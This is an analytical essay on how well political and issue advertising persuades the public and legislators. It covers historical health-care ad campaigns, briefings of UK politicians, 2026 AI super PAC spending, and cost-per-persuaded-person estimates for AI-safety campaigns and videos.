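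Politicians then made Harry and Louise famous when the Clintons attacked the ads and the Democratic National Committee released a parody. A University of Pennsylvania study found that news about the White House's fight over the ads took up more airtime than the insurers could have bought. Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired one of the House committees handling the bill, negotiated with the insurers to keep the ads out of the districts of two key members. That negotiation is the clearest sign that the ads mattered to legislators, because the insurers could use ads they had not yet run as leverage.

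Kathleen Hall Jamieson, an expert on political advertising at the same university, argued that even if the ads did not sway the public, they might influence members of Congress who believed the public was listening. In a survey taken after the plan failed, three quarters of the members who responded said public opinion had been a "very important" factor. However, their answers may overstate its role, since members who voted as the insurers wanted would rather credit voters than insurers.

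The ads worked through the public as well as through politicians and the press. They gave viewers a free phone number, and the campaign picked out the most active callers to sign petitions or contact legislators.

Other researchers think the ads' role in the plan's defeat was overstated. The plan was more than 1,000 pages long, and members of Congress put forward 27 proposals. In a 1994 poll for the *Wall Street Journal* and NBC, 76% of people found the plan's features at least somewhat appealing when they were not told whose plan it was. Many people had evidently turned against the plan without disliking its contents. Misleading ads could explain that, but so could a year of news about politicians fighting over the plan.

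Goddard said the goal was to change the plan, not defeat it. He has a reason to present himself as moderate, but the insurers' behaviour partly supports his account. When they brought back the Harry and Louise ads in June 1994, they spent $2 million to press lawmakers to drop limits on medical spending and let insurers keep charging older people and smokers more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Harry, Louise Ads Return to Tweak, Fight Health Reform*. This kind of advertising may be better suited to the more modest aim of changing particular clauses than to stopping a bill.

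### More money and no detectable effect

In 2009 interest groups spent over $200 million on television ads about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health bill. That was at least ten times the cost of the earlier Harry and Louise ads, not adjusted for inflation. The actors who had played Harry and Louise appeared in a new ad, this time in favour of reform.

Reynolds and Hall (2018), in *Issue Advertising and Legislative Voting on the Affordable Care Act*, compared how much advertising about the law reached each congressional district with how House members voted in committee and on the floor. They found negligible evidence that the ads affected either kind of vote. This held even among the members most likely to switch, and even when the analysis did not account for groups choosing where to advertise, an omission that should exaggerate the ads' effect.

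This is the best evidence on whether issue ads change votes in Congress, and it is discouraging for anyone planning to buy them. But large effects could have cancelled out, because both sides advertised. The study also measured votes, whereas Rostenkowski struck his bargain while his committee was still working on the bill. Most members have little freedom to change sides by the time the president's main proposal reaches a floor vote. They may have more freedom on AI bills that don't yet divide the parties.

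### Which legislators to aim at

A group may do better by running ads that help legislators who already agree with it than by running threatening ads in the districts of undecided ones. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists mostly work by giving chosen legislators information, political intelligence and labour, so that they can do more of what they already wanted to do, rather than by buying votes or changing minds. By the same logic, an ad thanking an ally for sponsoring an AI bill could be more useful than one attacking an opponent, because it reduces the ally's risk in continuing to push the bill.

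Hall and Reynolds (2012), in *Targeted Issue Advertising and Legislative Strategy*, studied issue ads in a fight over Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The subtitle, *The Inside Ends of Outside Lobbying*, refers to groups using public ads to support their lobbying inside the legislature. This strategy makes the ads' effect harder to measure. If groups advertise mostly in their allies' districts, members from districts with many ads will tend to vote the groups' way even if the ads have no influence.

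Pressuring wavering legislators can also backfire. In 1994 the Democratic National Committee planned television ads aimed at wavering Democrats, and Senator Bob Kerrey, a Democrat facing re-election, called the idea "stupid". A senator who changes his vote after such an ad looks as if he gave in to it, so he may refuse to switch.

### Telling legislators what their voters think

A group that wants to tell legislators about public opinion can send them poll results directly instead of running ads. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tried this in New Mexico in 2008. They polled voters on a spending proposal and sent randomly chosen state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

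Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to view an online summary of their constituents' opinions on several issues. Only 11% did so, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. The New Mexico legislators each received one number about a vote they were about to take, which probably explains much of the difference. An AI group with a poll showing support for a bill should therefore send legislators their district's result shortly before the vote. If it has only a national poll, legislators can assume their own district is different.

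Messages from constituents can also influence legislators. Daniel Bergan randomly assigned some New Hampshire legislators to receive an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill and found that they were more likely to vote for the bill. This supports using ads that ask viewers to write to their representative, provided enough viewers do.

### Three AI campaigns with small audiences

On 2 November 2023, The Citizens, a nonprofit journalism organisation, aimed online ads at people in and around Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding its AI Safety Summit. The ads used AI-generated images and accused the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, of letting Twitter, Meta and other platforms control him and set the AI agenda. They protested against the summit's emphasis on future catastrophe. "AI risks aren't frontier, they're here," said the group's director, Clara Maguire, in *Advocates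 Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads Calling Out Sunak's Fealty*. The group's concerns included digitally altered images and threats to elections.

The ads came too late to influence the summit's main result, because the governments had published their joint declaration the day before. Location targeting also can't distinguish ministers from caterers or police officers. The Citizens offered interviews to the press on the morning the ads started, so reporters may have been as important an audience as the delegates. The group's announcement didn't include cost or view figures.

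In 2024, the Future of Life Institute ran a newspaper ad aimed at one person, California Governor Gavin Newsom. The legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans, and only Newsom's decision remained. The institute addressed him by name, said the world looked to California for groundbreaking AI, and asked him to sign the bill to protect both the public and innovation. It didn't mention catastrophe or threaten him, but made a flattering argument that he could have repeated when signing.

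Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The veto doesn't prove that the ad had no influence, but the ad had little chance to change his mind. Months of lobbying had already shown him how strongly each side felt, and a newspaper page is cheap enough that buying one was little further evidence of that. He signed a narrower AI safety law a year later, but it is unclear whether the ad contributed.

On 30 June 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI, a new group that wants left and right to press for AI regulation together, began a six-figure ad campaign in the Washington area. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two spots. In the one for Fox News and Newsmax, Senator Ted Cruz asks Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk answers "Likely 20 percent", and Steve Bannon then warns that companies will eliminate technology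 workers. In the one for MSNBC and CNN, the podcaster Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders talk about jobs. Each spot uses speakers its audience already listens to, but in The Hill's description only the conservative one mentions human extinction.

A small budget buys many more impressions per person when the ads are concentrated in Washington. If the group spent $500,000 at the $30 CPM assumed earlier, it bought about 17 million impressions. Spread across the country, that would be one for every 16 adults. In the Washington television market, which has roughly five million adults, it would be more than three per adult.

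The next day, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from President Trump's budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Cruz had led the push for the measure. The ads can't have created that majority, because they had been running for less than a day and governors and senators of both parties had opposed the measure for weeks. But the ads may have given some senators a little more political cover.

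### Briefing legislators directly

Briefing many legislators can cost less than a state ad campaign. Since December 2024, ControlAI has briefed members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies and asked them to sign a statement about superintelligence. The statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. About three advisers did the briefing, which works out to about 31 signatures per adviser per year.

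The assessment, which concludes that ControlAI deserves more funding, is not independent. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The writers disclose all of this and invite criticism.

They also compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and place its recruitment speed "at or near the top". That ranking looks less impressive counting only members of the House of Commons (MPs). Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures, and about half of the other 93 sit in the unelected House of Lords.

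| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Time | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement calling for binding AI regulation | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

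The paper's best counterargument is that ControlAI had a harder job. The People's Pledge started with a wealthy chairman, a friendly press and 61% public support, whereas ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and a subject most MPs had never considered. According to the paper, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI began. The Big Ask also had well over 100 staff at Friends of the Earth behind it, and signing a parliamentary motion commits an MP to very little.

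ControlAI won over about 48.5% of the politicians it met who were not already supporters. Like the chatbot users who rated how far they had changed their minds, these politicians had agreed to take part. The meetings also don't account for all the signatures. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and even if each was with a different unconvinced politician, only about 78 would have signed at that rate. The other 47 or so must have signed without a meeting or before it began.

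Mass emails account for only a few of the signatures ControlAI has collected from politicians. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. An ad that asks viewers to write to their legislators may need to generate a great many letters to win over one politician whom a half-hour meeting could have persuaded. FLI's $1.2 million in North Carolina advertising comes to about $7,000 for each of the state's 170 legislators, which would pay for many meetings. But the ads also reach voters, and a legislator may take a briefing more seriously after hearing about the subject at home.

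### Why signatures are not policy

ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, but the statement it asks MPs to sign doesn't call for a ban or commit them to vote for anything. It says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It mentions extinction only to report that scientists and company leaders have called the risk a global priority.

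The work has led to some parliamentary activity, including two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. Because the sponsor already supported the cause, this help is close to the kind of subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe. Eleven of the 650 MPs co-sponsored the amendment, which the Commons had not considered when the assessment appeared.

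In Britain the government controls most of what Parliament votes on, and the AI industry has far more access to ministers than its critics do. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, companies outnumbered other voices by nearly nine to one. The comparison isn't like for like, because ControlAI mostly briefs MPs and peers who are not ministers, and the records leave out informal contacts. Access to ministers still matters, because they can easily ignore 125 signatures and it is hard to pass a bill without their support. A group that can't get a meeting with a minister might do better to run posters and local newspaper ads in that minister's constituency. British rules allow these, and even a small campaign would be hard for the minister's staff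 to miss.

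## Election ads funded by AI groups in 2026

In the 2026 midterms, two rival networks of super PACs, both funded largely by people and companies in the AI industry, bought ads for and against candidates for Congress. Many of the ads never mentioned AI. The networks spent most heavily in the primaries. In November, the candidates they had backed in safe seats won and most of the Republicans they had backed in close races lost, but these results are poor evidence of the ads' effects.

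### Two networks and their money

Leading the Future, the parent of Build American AI, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Koltai. Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that the Brockmans together gave $25 million and that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. That leaves about $50 million from the firm itself.

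Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run it. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic.

Each network buys ads through one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. The table gives the sums Koltai found in federal filings shortly before the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
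|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big, $20 million | Jobs and Democracy, $19.4 million |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission, $20 million | Defending Our Values, $8.2 million |

Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Yet Public First Action passed more than $24 million to its super PACs. If the stipulation covers all $40 million Anthropic gave, the election money came from other donors, whom the nonprofit does not have to name. But Anthropic's donations could still pay for the group's other work and free up those donors' money for election ads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network.

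Published totals for this spending differ. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million. The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself and probably includes work that does not appear in federal filings.

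### Ads about everything except AI

Some of the roughly 300 online video campaigns that Koltai studied for the investigative group Bellingcat made opposite political appeals with money from the same donors. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors paid for both ads. Public First's committees also took opposite positions on President Trump in their Texas ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four ads mentions AI.

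Gober's television ad mentioned "promoting American technology investment" in the race with China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it (Texas Public Radio, 2026, *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races*), and Gober won his primary.

Some attack ads also avoided the subject of AI. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. According to *The Influence Machine*, a blog post, Think Big's ads accused him of helping immigration authorities deport people because he used to work for the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir.

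A group that cares only about AI has good reasons to advertise on other subjects. It wants to elect sympathetic legislators, and few people choose a candidate over AI policy, so its best ads are about whatever wins votes in that district. Pro-industry groups could also lose votes by mentioning AI, since most Americans think AI is bad for society. And the legislators a group hopes to influence can find out who paid for an ad even if voters can't.

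Sledge describes the crypto super PAC Fairshake as the model for AI groups' election spending. Fairshake built up a huge fund, spent it against candidates who favoured rules the crypto industry disliked, and rewarded allies in both parties. This kind of spending threatens candidates whatever the ads are about.

As a result, most of this money probably did little to change what the public thinks about AI. A voter who sees an ad about McAdams standing up to MAGA learns nothing about chatbots or superintelligence, so the $79 million shouldn't count as spending on public persuasion about AI. A candidate who wins with such ads also can't claim that voters endorsed a position on AI. Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat whom Public First supported, can make that claim more credibly because he made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign.

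The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, took the opposite approach in Michigan with a seven-figure ad about AI safeguards. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group spent just over $1 million in support of Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate. That is about 13 cents per adult in Michigan, close to what FLI budgeted per adult in North Carolina.

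Not every ad that mentions AI argues for safeguards. The Alliance's ad in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Republicans who saw the ad could easily conclude that regulating AI is a left-wing cause.

Rogers lost, as did the Republicans the Alliance backed for Senate in Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Republicans lost all over the country that night, and the Alliance spent only $171,000 in Iowa, so these defeats don't show that voters reject ads about AI.

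### Most of the money went to primaries

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's explanation, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, was that primaries are a better place to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI policy. That makes sense if ads have more effect where party labels can't guide voters, though the evidence on primaries is uncertain.

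Primary results can make ads look more effective than they are. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary for Congress by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. "I got crushed," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026). Ads usually shift the vote by a small fraction of 30 points, so he would very probably have lost without them.

Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Bores, an author of an AI law, in the June Democratic primary. The group spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. All outside groups together spent more than $40 million on the race, so the AI ads were only part of what voters saw. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so Leading the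 Future did not get an opponent of AI laws in Bores's place.

NDTV Profit reported that the victory mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

### The November results

The table shows some of the contested races, with the sums and early vote counts that Sataua and White reported. In North Carolina, Alabama and Nebraska, the AI groups spent the money on the primary.

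| Race | What the AI groups paid for | Sum | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and Building the Future for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | American Mission for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
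| Florida, 25th District | Think Big for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Defending Our Values for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost to Rutinel |
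| Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future did much better in races where it took fewer risks. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress, with two races undecided at the time, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Public First's winners included Rutinel, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law.

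A third group, Guardrails Alliance, also wants stronger regulation. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout and more than $1 million against the California congressman Jimmy Gomez, and it also campaigned against Flint. All three candidates lost.

### Why win rates don't measure the ads

Leading the Future had a win rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, but the difference mostly reflects which candidates each group picked. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same effect in Fairshake's results. All 74 of its candidates who were clear or likely favourites won, but only 10 of the 18 in competitive races did. Small donations to near-certain winners buy goodwill and raise a group's win rate.

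To illustrate with invented odds, suppose 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 97.5% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 25% chance. The group should then expect 41 wins, the number it actually won, even if its ads had no effect.

Counting only close races removes this problem but leaves too few races to show whether the ads worked. If ads raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, a group that backed ten such candidates would expect six wins instead of five, but it would win six or more about 38% of the time even without ads. Vote shares are more informative than wins if the group chooses at random where to advertise.

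The national swing was also far larger than any likely effect of the ads. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and Graham lost it by more than four. The AI groups spent $4.8 million, or about $1.10 for each adult in the state, roughly eight times what FLI spent per adult in North Carolina. The result doesn't show whether the ads helped her by a few points or hurt her. They may have hurt her because her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

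Timing makes the ads look less effective than they were. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, entered the South Carolina race in the final weeks, when the seat already seemed to be in danger. When groups rush to help candidates who are in trouble, their spending is associated with defeat even if it helps. If the effect of primary ads fades within weeks, Buckhout's defeat in November is not evidence of whether ads that ran months earlier worked.

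AI groups spent $79 million on ads for the midterms, less than 1% of the more than $11 billion spent on political advertising. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent over $558 million and lost all five of its top races. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, so an AI group's ad in one of those races was only one of many influences on voters.

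### How each side explained the result

Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and told Miller and colleagues that Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". Shaunna Thomas, the founder of Guardrails Alliance, credited the revolt against data centres and said that standing with the technology industry was a catastrophe. The exit poll on AI gives them some support, but the Republicans Public First backed in Florida and Alabama lost, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's AI backers.

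Some people on the industry's side were also disappointed. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes thought the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all" where it most needed to. She did not cite a test of the message, though the sign-ups Build American AI collected with it are consistent with her view.

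Critics think Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators more than to win seats. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, a Daily Caller News Foundation article, quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project describing the group's message to lawmakers as "Be afraid". If that was the aim, the November losses weakened the threat. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending from now on.

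Leading the Future claimed successes, but some of the people it helped may not support its agenda. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. McAdams now calls for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the group's position and wants federal legislation that preserves American innovation.

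Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. He meant this as advice to build a broad coalition. But the same rule lets 41 senators block a bill, so the industry needs far fewer supporters in Congress to stop regulation than the safety groups need to pass it.

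## What it costs to persuade one person

An $8 million ad campaign could persuade people for $6 each or $10,000 each, or persuade nobody. The cost per person persuaded depends on the price of showing the ad, how often each person sees it, how much it changes opinion, and how much of the change lasts. Groups that publish a cost rarely give all four figures.

### The formula and an example

The cost per persuaded person is:

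spending ÷ (people reached × persuasion effect × share that lasts)

Suppose a group spends $8 million, the sum Combs reported for FLI's campaign. The other numbers in this example are assumptions. At a CPM of $25, the money buys 320 million impressions, enough to show the ad ten times to 32 million people. If the ads move opinion by one percentage point, they persuade 320,000 people at $25 each. If a fifth of that effect lasts until the vote the group cares about, 64,000 people are still persuaded, at $125 each. An effect that halves every week would shrink to a fifth in about 16 days.

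The same figure can be calculated more quickly without the budget. Ten impressions at 2.5 cents each cost 25 cents per person reached, so if the ads persuade one in every 100 people they reach, the cost is $25 per person persuaded. An $800,000 campaign would also pay $25 per person persuaded if the other numbers stayed the same.

The table changes the inputs.

| Change to the example | Cost per person persuaded at first | Cost per person still persuaded later |
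|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | $125 |
| CPM of $9 | $9 | $45 |
| CPM of $50 | $50 | $250 |
| 20 impressions each, with the same effect | $50 | $250 |
| Effect of 3 points | $8 | $42 |
| Effect of 0.1 points | $250 | $1,250 |
| One twentieth lasts | $25 | $500 |
| CPM of $9, effect of 3 points, half lasts | $3 | $6 |
| CPM of $50, effect of 0.1 points, one twentieth lasts | $500 | $10,000 |
| Effect of zero | Nobody persuaded | Nobody persuaded |

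A group buying ads knows the CPM (the price per thousand impressions) before it signs the contract, but it has to guess the ad's effect and how much of that effect will last, which both vary far more than the CPM. Finding an ad with twice the effect halves the cost per person persuaded, which is more than most buyers could save by negotiating the price of airtime.

The formula divides by the effect, so it gives no answer if the effect is zero. If the effect might be zero, the cost has no upper limit. For example, if an experiment finds an effect of one point with a margin of error of one point, the initial cost per person persuaded could be anything from $12.50 upwards, so publishing only a figure of $25 would be misleading. A group comparing two ads should average the number of people each might persuade, then divide each ad's spending by its average.

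The effect also has to apply to everyone counted as reached. If the one-point effect applies only to people who watch the ad, and 40% of the 32 million do, the cost per person persuaded rises to $62.50. Making the ads and paying staff add to the spending.

### Science Moms and the $9.76 supporter

Science Moms is a climate campaign aimed at suburban women, run by the organisation Potential Energy. In October 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, it ran extra ads in Georgia and North Carolina. According to AVDF (2025), a foundation that helps fund the campaign, the ads raised support for climate action by nine points at a cost of $9.76 per new supporter.

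Advertisers call an effect like this "lift" and commonly measure it with either a survey experiment or a test run by the platform that sells the ads. In its test, the platform withholds the ads from a random group of users and later puts a short question in everyone's feed. The campaign multiplies the lift by the number of people the ads reached, counts the result as new supporters, and divides its spending by that number. A platform's test is closer to real life than a survey experiment, but few users answer the question, and those who do may not be typical.

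AVDF writes that the campaign used randomised trials and focus groups, but does not say which produced the nine points. It also leaves out the number of people questioned, what the control group saw, the wording of the question and the time between seeing the ads and answering it. Without that interval, readers cannot tell how much of the effect lasted.

The implied spending is plausible. A cost of $9.76 per supporter gained and a nine-point effect imply spending of about 88 cents per person reached, enough for 35 impressions each at $25 per thousand. That is a heavy campaign, but possible in two states. The nine-point effect is harder to accept, since candidate ads in the Swayable archive moved vote choice by about one or two points on average. If the true effect was two points, each supporter cost $44, and if a fifth of that effect lasted, each lasting supporter cost $220.

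The $9.76 is also the most favorable figure available. Over 2024 as a whole, the cost per strong supporter was $19, down from $42 in 2021. AVDF reports that audiences were twice as receptive to climate messages after extreme weather, so the hurricanes may partly explain the low October cost. AI-safety groups might likewise persuade people more cheaply just after an attack by AI agents, but they would need to prepare ads in advance.

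Some of the other results are vague. AVDF credits the campaign with a 25% increase in the issue's salience over four years, which could mean a rise from 4% to 5% of women or from 40% to 50%. It values news coverage of the campaign's 2025 Super Bowl ad at $105 million. Such figures usually estimate what the same space would have cost to buy, which doesn't measure persuasion.

Campaigns, their funders and the companies that sell ads publish most lift figures, and all of them benefit from a low cost per supporter. A campaign whose test finds no effect can keep the result private. An AI group that wants donors to trust its figure could register the test in advance and let an outside researcher publish the result, whatever it is.

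### Minutes of attention per dollar

Some funders of AI-safety videos measure attention instead of persuasion. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranked YouTube channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. Chen works at Manifund, which funds such videos, so it has a practical use for the ranking and an interest in videos looking like good value. The formula is:

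quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa rates the audience. It is 1 for a random person, usually between 1 and 10, and perhaps a billion if the only viewer is the US president. Qf rates how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI-safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and rates how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear.

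Miles's own channel shows how much the ratings matter. By the post's estimates, his videos produced about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen gave his audience a rating of 12, which raises the score to about 380. They rated it highly largely because nearly all of the roughly 50 people they asked about AI-safety YouTubers named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. That makes sense for a funder who wants to recruit researchers, but a group trying to change public opinion would rate an ordinary swing-state voter at least as highly as one of Miles's viewers.

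The best channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, were among the best, as were well-made videos of five to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. The method subtracts a channel's income from its costs, so Cognitive Revolution's costs were counted as $250,000 instead of $750,000, which tripled its score.

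Abramovitch and Chen estimated that paying YouTube to promote a video costs three cents per 15-second view, or about eight minutes of viewing per dollar. A Super Bowl ad buys about the same. These are raw minutes, while the 150 to 300 are adjusted minutes. In raw minutes, Miles gets four times as much viewing per dollar as paid ads, which is a large advantage but far smaller than the adjusted figures suggest.

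Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI-safety videos, disputed his channel's place in the ranking. It gave his TikTok videos 18 minutes of viewing per dollar, but he calculated 389 because he thought it undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. Abramovitch stood by the costs because he had counted unpaid work for everyone. The ranking is too rough to choose between channels with similar scores, since new numbers from one creator can change an estimate twentyfold.

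These averages also describe channels that already have an audience. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for a three-month fellowship for 20 emerging creators. Most new channels never find a large audience, so the next dollar may buy far fewer minutes than the average dollar. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that they measured the average and that funders should care about what the next dollar buys.

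The more basic objection is that people can watch a video without being persuaded. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi argues that funders who want people to act should count actions per view. He cites a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations about how to email a representative, which led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. He believes a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations led to many fewer emails, though it had 1.4 million views. He also quotes the objection that the hundredth minute probably matters much less to a viewer than the first. Abramovitch replied that long videos are far more likely than short ones to make people act.

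Counting emails is better than counting minutes, but many of the people who emailed probably agreed with the video before they clicked on it. Trazzi also admits that his measure misses slow effects, such as a career change years later.

The persuasion effect of sponsored videos is unknown. At 120 minutes per dollar, having one person watch for ten minutes costs about eight cents. If a video changes the minds of 3% of viewers, each persuaded person costs about $2.80. If most viewers already worry about AI and it changes the minds of only 0.1%, the cost is $83. So sponsored videos could be much cheaper than television ads per person persuaded, or no better. A randomised test on a channel's typical audience would narrow the range.

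### ControlAI's plan for $50 million a year

ControlAI has published a budget for getting an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) allots $16 million of the $50 million to ads, plus about six marketing staff at $100,000 to $200,000 each. Public awareness would take about a third of the budget. Most of the rest would pay for briefing legislators in the US and other rich democracies, policy research, outreach to journalists and organising supporters.

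Miotti and colleagues assume that YouTube ads cost about $9 per thousand impressions on average, with a range from $3 to $23. At those rates, $16 million buys between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions. They expect around two billion in the United States, but they also assume that 60% of ad spending goes there. If the $16 million covers every country, the American share is $9.6 million, which buys only 1.1 billion impressions at the average rate. If it covers the US alone, total ad spending would be about $27 million, more than half the budget.

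They think people need to see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it. Their cautious figure of 800 million impressions works out to only about three per American adult, so they would probably concentrate the ads. They could reach 10% of adults about 30 times each, or 5% about 60 times.

The plan does not estimate how many people the ads would persuade. If ten impressions per person shift opinion by one percentage point, as in the example, then at $9 per thousand impressions it would cost $9 to persuade one person, or $45 if only a fifth of the effect lasts. Miotti and colleagues would reject this calculation, because they believe that most people haven't heard that superintelligence could cause extinction and readily accept it once someone explains. If so, informing people would be nearly the same as persuading them. Their main evidence is their meetings with politicians,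 who had chosen to attend. But in Kalla and Broockman's television experiment, voters learned a fact from an ad and hardly changed their opinions. People may resist the idea of extinction from AI less because it is a newer subject, but ControlAI could test that at little cost before spending $16 million.

ControlAI has 180,000 email subscribers and expects to reach two million within a year. About 2% of subscribers now contact a legislator when asked. At that rate, one request to two million people would produce 40,000 messages, or about 92 for each member of the House of Representatives. If subscribers on the larger list were less committed and only 0.2% acted, each member would get about nine.

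If all $16 million were spent recruiting the target of 1.8 million new subscribers, each would cost about $9. The target looks affordable, since the sign-up ads that Transformer examined cost Build American AI about $1 to $1.20 per sign-up, but signing up doesn't show that someone has been persuaded.

#### The 10% chance of a ban

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. A footnote explains that these probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". It also lists the barriers they considered:

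- keeping a good internal culture while growing very fast
- getting at least as many impressions per dollar as their lowest estimates
- proving the approach at $50 million and continuing to raise that much
- making the issue one of the ten most salient in the US and two or three other major countries
- getting governments to act on the right reasons
- turning this into a ban that major powers enforce, or that a coalition can impose on the rest

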